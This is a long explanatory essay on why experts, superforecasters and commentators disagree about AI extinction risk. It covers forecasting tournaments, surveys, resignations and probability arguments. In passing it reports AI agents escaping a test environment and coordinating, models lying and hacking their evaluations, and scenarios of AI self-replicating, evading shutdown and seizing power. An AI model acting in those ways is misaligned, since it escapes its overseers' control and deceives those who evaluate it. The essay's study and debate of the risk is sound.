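This explains why a new benchmark record would not move them much, since it shows only what a system can do. Evidence that companies were giving AI agents wide powers with little supervision would be more relevant to their view. The Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company, drew a good deal of attention in 2026. AI agents under test got out of a closed environment, searched the internet for solutions and coordinated with one another. This is some evidence that control can fail, but it doesn't show that the failures will be too large to correct.

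The Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, was not alarmed by the same incident. Talking to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" made famous by science fiction, and compared it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow, though he has suggested that machines may already have reached something like general intelligence. He contrasts AI with biological warfare and nuclear war, which he says people really understand. That understanding is a reason to be more confident in estimates of those two risks, but a poorly understood risk is not necessarily small.

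### Scott Aaronson and the argument with Steven Pinker

Scott Aaronson has described his change of mind in more detail than most. Around 2008 he agreed with most of his colleagues that the warnings of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, were "comically premature". By 2022 he was arguing with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. In his summary, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), Aaronson writes that he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, while Pinker and several others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, were more impressed by its blunders.

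Everyone in that exchange had the same transcripts, but those who focused on the blunders expected them to reveal a lasting defect, while those who focused on the abilities expected larger models to make fewer mistakes. In this case the disagreement was settled fairly quickly. GPT-4 could answer one of Marcus's examples, a question about how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to two others.

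Aaronson spent the next two years working on AI safety at OpenAI. In a 2025 piece titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he responded to the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. He called the abilities of recent AI the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime. He also pointed out that models had lied in pursuit of goals and hacked the tests meant to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had predicted. Companies, he added, had raced one another and dropped earlier safety promises. He wished he had not needed "empirical reality", along with good writing, to persuade him.

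In Aaronson's account, the new abilities made the question urgent. The lying and the racing are stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had predicted them and many of his critics had not. A fair test would also count his many other predictions, including the wrong ones. Aaronson accepts that some failed but thinks the main one was right.

Aaronson still has two large doubts. He doubts strong versions of orthogonality, the idea that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, so that a brilliant machine could have almost any goal. He debated this with Soares in 2025. He also suspects there must be practical obstacles to an AI inventing self-replicating machines that consume the surface of the Earth within days. But he thinks that a reader who accepts only a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious.

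One reader objected that warnings in 2015 would have achieved nothing, because useful safety research needs real AI systems to study. Aaronson largely agreed, and added that the early warnings may have made matters worse by drawing the attention of people who went on to found or fund DeepMind and OpenAI. He thinks he was wrong in 2008 about how soon the danger might come, but he still defends having asked then what anyone wanted him to do about it.

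A long, structured public debate about the origin of Covid-19 also changed Aaronson's mind. He had thought it more likely than not that the virus escaped from a laboratory, but after reading the debate he put the chance at about 15%. He remains interested in arguments about AI and announced that he would host Soares at the University of Texas in February for a talk and questions (Aaronson, 2026).

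Scott Aaronson has since seen evidence about AI capability in the research area of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz. Planet Musings (2026), which collects blog posts by mathematicians and physicists, carries his announcement of a talk by Moshkovitz. She had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009 and had just spent several weeks trying to understand OpenAI's proof of it. He draws no conclusion about danger in the announcement.

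The argument with Pinker resumed in September 2026, with the psychiatrist Scott Alexander in Aaronson's place. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate about extinction. Pinker refused, calling such debates a spectator sport, and wrote an open letter instead. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He still thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated, arguing that the familiar scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

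Pinker's letter also repeated the objection from his exchange with Aaronson. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can gain knowledge only from observation and experiment. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate it from animals to people to superintelligence.

Alexander replied that the same argument would make "bigger" meaningless. A snake may be longer than a person but not as tall, so "bigger" is sometimes ambiguous, yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. He thinks "more intelligent" works the same way when someone compares GPT-6 with GPT-3. He also cited research in which a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on different tests, which is evidence against the idea that their abilities are unrelated.

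The reply is a good answer to the claim that intelligence cannot be compared. It is less effective against Pinker's point about experiments, because a very clever system might still have to wait for laboratory results, and it does not address the distinction between intelligence and the desire to dominate. Pinker has in effect conceded much of what he and Aaronson argued about in 2022. He now takes seriously the dangers of AI agents without proper constraints, bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and he wants independent oversight of AI companies. But he has not accepted Alexander's estimate of a 20% chance of extinction.

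### What colleagues seem to think

Researchers also look to their colleagues' opinions, which they can misjudge. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people who worked on language processing for their own opinions and for a guess at how others would answer. 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents had expected 47% to agree.

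In the same survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Many researchers probably didn't realise how many of their colleagues shared this worry. People who think they are alone in a view tend to keep quiet, which leads others who hold it to think they are alone too.

Some observers think this silence broke in 2026. *AI #185*, an issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, described a "preference cascade", in which people admit to a view they already hold because they see others admitting it. It said the cascade had begun before the young researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and that his resignation greatly intensified it. A month later, *AI #189* said the cascade was still strong.

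Mowshowitz has long been worried about extinction, so he may see a cascade more readily than others would. Nobody seems to have asked the same researchers for their private estimates before and after September 2026, which would show whether their beliefs changed or only their willingness to state them. If the newsletter is right, many of the new statements reveal opinions that people already held, and treating each one as a new discovery counts the same evidence repeatedly. Outsiders can still learn from the statements, which correct a mistaken impression of what experts believed.

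### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies have better access to unreleased systems than anyone else, but also more reason to play down the danger, because their pay depends on the technology. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, with an average of 3.57 against 3.27. But only about 18 people from industry took part, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Gates found a similarly small difference, also within the margin of error.

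In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number of signatories at about 1,337, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere.

Coxon went further, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly supported him, giving the estimate of more than 10% that Hinton later endorsed. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned.

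Some critics see these warnings as advertising. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and its makers sound important. It points out that nearly everyone who issues such warnings keeps working at the companies. It also argues that the warnings make the technology seem inevitable, because they lead the public to ask how to build it instead of whether to.

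Suspicion is reasonable when a company's leaders call their own product dangerous, since they might say so whether or not it were true. It doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up his job, and it doesn't explain Bengio's warnings, because he had no such product to sell. Defector maintains that the industry's alarmists overwhelmingly want neither a halt nor a slowdown, but the employees' letter asked for ways to slow development down. The letter did not ask for a halt, though, and most of the people who signed it presumably went back to work.

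Hubinger's position is harder to interpret. Someone who believed in a 10% risk might stay to reduce it, thinking that a less careful researcher would otherwise take the job, or might stay for the salary and the interesting work. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart. Resigning is more informative because the person gives something up, as David Parnas did when he left the missile-shield panel. But Parnas had long experience and gave detailed reasons, whereas Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher whose best-known statements were a few short posts.

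Researchers can also resign for reasons unrelated to extinction. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on how to keep AI from seeking power, left Google DeepMind because he objected to its contract with the Pentagon. He told Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that he put the chance of doom at 25%, but he also believes that technical alignment research is going better than expected. His departure is evidence about the company's conduct, not about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

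Prospect raises a different objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives: journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who says the news media believe insiders too readily and class their critics as sceptics. Building a language model does not make someone an authority on how governments would respond to a crisis, or on how a machine might wipe out a species. Field's results support the objection, since many AI researchers barely knew the main ideas in the argument about losing control of AI. But the objection also applies to researchers who say there is nothing to worry about.

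## What happens when people who disagree debate the risk for months?

Vael Gates spoke to each researcher once, and Severin Field's participants read for about five minutes, so neither study could show the effect of months of debate. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the dangers of AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and could win money by persuading one another.

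### The tournament of 2022

Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons, 12 on biological threats, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run dangers to humanity in general. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the economist who led the study, calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues. The superforecasters in the study may also have been more worried than other superforecasters, because three of them told Karger they would not join a study of risks they thought negligible.

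Participants first gave their estimates privately. The organisers then put experts and superforecasters in separate teams to discuss the questions online and revise their answers. Next they merged the teams, so that the two sides had to deal with each other's arguments, and at the end each team saw what the other teams had concluded. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. Participants wrote more than five million words in support of their estimates.

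Teammates voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions that events would settle by 2024 or 2030, the Institute also set aside money to reward accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the error. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they state 70%, but 0.25 if they state 90%.

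A bonus payable in 2100 gives people little reason to forecast carefully now, so for the long-range questions the Institute rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers could be checked. People paid to match a group of superforecasters did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than people who earned nothing for a good forecast. However, the tournament's headline figures are the participants' own opinions, for which they received no such reward.

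The table gives the final median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000, according to Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
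| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |

The last row shows that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The two groups agreed where people could estimate a frequency from the geological record, but disagreed about dangers that have no such record. The disagreement has practical consequences. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for biological catastrophe, and his results on whether faster science does more good than harm depend heavily on which group he believes.

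### How little they moved

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, moving slightly further from the experts' original view, so there is no sign that the experts' arguments persuaded them.

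The fall in the experts' median is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that this affected the final estimates much, but he calls it a big problem for measuring changes. He adds that growing public attention to AI safety could have reassured some experts during the tournament. The Institute concluded that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

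Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found some of very high quality, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert cited the figures in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinions, and neither got any further. Participants who commented on the announcement complained about slow, anonymous comment threads. One said he waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details of the question by the time they came.

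Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the argument too thinly over 59 questions. Many other superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with a man who believed that no machine could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey supposed there were other obstacles that the two of them never discussed.

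Better arguments about how soon advanced AI will arrive would probably have closed only part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. The median expert expected it by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060, a modest difference for such an uncertain question. After the tournament, the Institute asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. The two sides differed much more about what capable AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

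People who thought AI especially dangerous also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. Karger suggests that some people may simply be pessimists, or that the dangers may be connected. For instance, if AI makes it easier to build biological weapons, a person who fears AI ought to fear the other dangers more. The tournament cannot separate these explanations.

Even so, when the Institute asked both groups how they would divide extra money or researchers among the dangers, they usually gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster can think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still believe that too few people are working on the risk.

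### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it fairly likely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recruited through the effective altruism community or through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

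Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of its probability went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. The worried group's drop was partly due to events outside the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

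Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. A shortage of time is harder to rule out. The worried group spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics, so the sceptics may have heard a weaker case than that group could have made. Even so, Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

The main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change a person's view of the main claim. The organisers wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030. It is hard to find a crux that can be expected to narrow a disagreement. A consistent person's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both sides give each answer the same probability, learning the answer will on average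 leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap can be expected to narrow only if they disagree about how likely the answers are.

For example, suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is an even chance that a test will find a dangerous ability in AI by 2030. Finding one would raise their estimate to 30%, and not finding one would lower it to 20%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% thinks there is a 1% chance of finding such an ability, which would raise their estimate to 1%. An onlooker who averages their two forecasts would put the chance of finding one at 25.5%. If the onlooker is right, the worried person's estimate should average about 22.6% by 2030 and the sceptic's about 0.3%. The gap between them would shrink by 2.7 percentage points from its original 24.9.

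The best real question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The Institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance, but it would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Evidence that strong would move a person who began at 25% to 77%.

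Progress in making AI systems safe also mattered to the worried group, as did whether great powers would go to war, which might start a race to build AI. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal new technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI ability were weak cruxes for both groups, though people often argue about them.

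The sceptics did not dismiss the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The sceptics put the chance of AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, and widened the question to include a very large fall in population or in human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

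The two groups' dates reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics generally waited for a demonstration that the steps held in practice. The sceptics' approach resembles the preference for evidence over philosophy that Gates and Burns found among AI researchers, though most of the sceptics here were generalists.

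### A theorem about disagreement

All this looks odder in light of a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people have the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for a claim, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

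Suppose Alice and Bob both start by thinking a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Each privately runs a test that gives a warning 80% of the time if the machine is faulty and 20% of the time if it is sound. Alice gets a warning and raises her estimate to 80%, while Bob gets none and lowers his to 20%. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out the other's test result from the number alone. The two results cancel, so both return to 50%. If both had seen warnings, each would have said 80% and then moved to 94%, so people can agree on a figure outside the range of their first estimates.

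The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob, including their estimates. Alice also has private information, but her estimate would be the same for any private information consistent with the common knowledge, because the estimate is itself common knowledge. Averaging over all the private information she might have therefore gives the same number, and this average is the probability of the claim given only the common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Since they share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so their estimates are equal.

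On this view, an expert in the tournament who heard a superforecaster say 0.5% would take the figure as evidence that a capable person had seen something reassuring, and the superforecaster would take the expert's 6% as evidence of something alarming. Hardly anyone seems to have reasoned that way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the lack of movement in the forecasts puzzling if the participants were methodical Bayesians.

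The shared prior is the condition that most clearly fails. One side started from the fact that most change is slow and the other from the extinction of the mammoths, and the theorem does not imply that either should give way. Some philosophers and economists think that rational people with the same information should have the same prior, but nobody has a procedure for finding it in a case like this.

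Participants saw each other's figures in the later stages, but Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI thought other people's long-range estimates were higher than they were. Someone else's estimate also gives people a reason to change their own only if they believe it was well reasoned. Superforecasters who suspected the experts of falling for hype had no such reason, and neither did McCluskey, who thought the superforecasters had not looked closely at AI.

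Karger and colleagues suspect that the participants were not very Bayesian. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but ordinary ones about the next few years. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come later, with little early warning.

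Participants treated some people's opinions as evidence. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is most likely because participants trusted their peers' reasoning, so a change of mind among them would mean that something surprising had happened. Participants gave their opponents' reasoning much less credit.

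Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he lowered it to between 20% and 25% after seeing the tournament's results. The results embarrassed him because he normally tells people to take well-qualified forecasters seriously. He didn't go lower mainly because of McCluskey's account of the discussions. The sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, seemed to him much weaker than their credentials. He also joked that the two groups had set him an example by refusing to defer to each other.

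### Checking the short-range forecasts

By the middle of 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (a count that presumably treats the same question about different years as separate). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical scores, and the differences were well within what chance would produce. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

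On AI, however, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result. The first three rows are tests of language models on competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and comprehension of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
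| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of these results was between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The four results are far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models produced them all. It is therefore safer to count them as little more than one surprise than to multiply the ratios as if they were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Counted the safer way, the results still favour the experts' view of how fast AI would improve.

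The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On both AI and climate technology, the experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters.

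Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change, or that recent trends would continue. These simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the assumption that trends would continue.

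The Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about each danger as the least accurate. Every correlation between accuracy and worry was close to zero.

The test provided little evidence about whether the two sides' estimates of extinction risk are equally good, because people who were very worried about AI and people who were not had made similar forecasts for the next few years. Accuracy over two or three years may also require different skills from judging how governments and machines will behave in 2080.

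The superforecasters' wrong forecasts about AI give them only a limited reason to raise their estimates of the risk, since they say that even the arrival of general AI by 2070 would justify an estimate of only about 1%. To reach the experts' 3%, they would also need to change their minds about what such systems would do. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the Institute followed up with a few of the tournament's participants, and most did not want to change their estimates.

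The next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. After AI's proofs of 2026, both figures look too low. This question is also a better test than most of the 2024 ones because the two groups' forecasts were so different.

### The panel's second answer

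In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It repeated the question in the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the answers changed.

Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided their probability among the levels, and the Institute calculated the average level each group expected.

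Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by more than half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nobody had asked the panelists to persuade each other. The change probably came from watching AI improve, although they also read the news and each other's published forecasts.

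Most individuals changed little, with about 74% ending within one level of where they had started. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Even when the average rises steadily, many people may be moving in opposite directions, and some of them may simply have answered more carelessly on one occasion. The shift in the most common answer is clearer. In 2025, the largest share of the superforecasters, 38%, thought a technology of the decade was the most likely outcome. By 2026, the largest share, 43%, chose a technology of the century.

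Superforecasters also no longer seem to expect advanced AI later than experts do. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected it 14 years later than its experts did. When the panel forecast the year by which most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. The people and the definition differ from those of 2022, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but the order has reversed. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and experts by 2030.

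AI may be progressing faster than even these forecasts predicted. The median expert and superforecaster expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

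These results don't show that the panel became more afraid, because the scale measures the size of AI's effect, and a technology could reach level 10 by ending disease or by ending humanity. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. If the Institute repeats the ninth wave's questions about catastrophe before the panel ends in 2028, the answers will show whether opinions about AI's danger converge as quickly as opinions about the size of its effect.

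## Why can a clear argument leave a careful reader unconvinced?

The sceptics and worriers who debated AI risk for eight weeks could summarise each other's arguments well, but they barely changed their views. A reader can follow every step of an argument, find no mistake, and still doubt the conclusion. This doubt is often reasonable, and sometimes simple arithmetic shows how much of it is justified.

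### Mistakes that nobody has noticed

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists estimated the risk by studying cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding in space for billions of years. If such collisions produced dangerous clumps of strange matter, some clumps would have ended up inside new stars and destroyed them. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, so the physicists put the chance of disaster at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

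Ord and colleagues point out that this calculation has about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. That is over a million times the two-in-a-billion risk the physicists calculated, which is the chance of disaster only if their calculation is right.

To find the overall chance, let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway, or the argument is unsound and the disaster happens. Both cannot be true at once, so their probabilities add up:

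P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The physicists had estimated only the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. Nobody knows the chance if it is unsound, but Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand to illustrate a similar case. With that value and a 0.3% chance of error in the argument, the total chance of disaster is about three in a million, which is 1,500 times the physicists' figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a mistake.

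The argument did contain a mistake, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a danger, but nobody could have known that in advance.

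One remedy is to combine arguments that would not fail together. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might make tiny black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced them without harm. If they lost their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

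There is a limit to how small a risk an argument can establish. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no argument about untested physics is anywhere near that reliable.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper and conclude that even if it has a 90% chance of being wrong, a reader who put the risk at one in a billion should raise that estimate to about one in ten million.

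The same formula applies to a warning, but there the doubt lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50%. A reader gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound and thinks that otherwise the risk is 0.1%. The total is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0509, or about 5.1%

This reader thinks the argument is probably wrong and has good reason not to accept its conclusion, but should still put the risk at about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% figure. To keep the total risk estimate below 1%, the reader would have to give the argument less than a 1.8% chance of being sound. Finding a doubtful step rarely justifies a number that low, although finding a fatal error does.

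The total depends heavily on the 10%, and it is hard to know how to choose that number. For biomedical papers, researchers have used retractions to estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred are seriously flawed. Nobody has a similar record for arguments about future machines. If another reader gives the argument a 0.1% chance of being sound, the total is only 0.15%, and the formula gives no way to tell which reader is right.

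Some readers suspect a trick, because anyone could demand attention by describing a vast disaster and claiming a tiny chance of it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This only partly answers the objection, because someone inventing a disaster can claim any probability. Readers can reject an invented disaster because the argument for it is almost certainly unsound, so they still have to judge whether the argument about AI is sound.

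### Long chains of premises

An argument can also fail to convince without containing any mistake. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has six premises about the period up to 2070. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
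| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

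"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" gives each of its six premises a probability of at least 40%, but multiplying them gives only about 5% for the conclusion, which covers permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. A reader can therefore find every step quite plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The result is also unstable. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result from 5% to 12%, and few people can judge such questions to within ten points. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also found that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.

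People who think the risk is higher often reply that splitting a claim into stages makes it look less likely than it is, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI, gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%, split into two dozen smaller claims that must all be true. Each smaller claim would need a probability of about 99.6% for the total to come to 90%. Most people hesitate to sound so certain, and if they said 95% each time, the original claim would appear to have a 29% chance.

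People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier stages have happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite everyone's interest in preventing it, that would be evidence that governments control AI poorly. A reader should then be more worried about the next stage than they would be today.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, made these objections in response to *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger listed five ways things could turn out well, such as ordinary training giving AI good goals, or a near miss frightening people into shutting dangerous systems down. He gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones had failed, which leaves a 2.6% chance that all five fail.

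The blogger had anticipated the objection in his review. He wrote that he was allowing for the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. But the 2.6% covered only AI that acts against its makers. He put the danger of people misusing superintelligence at 8%, so his total was closer to 10%.

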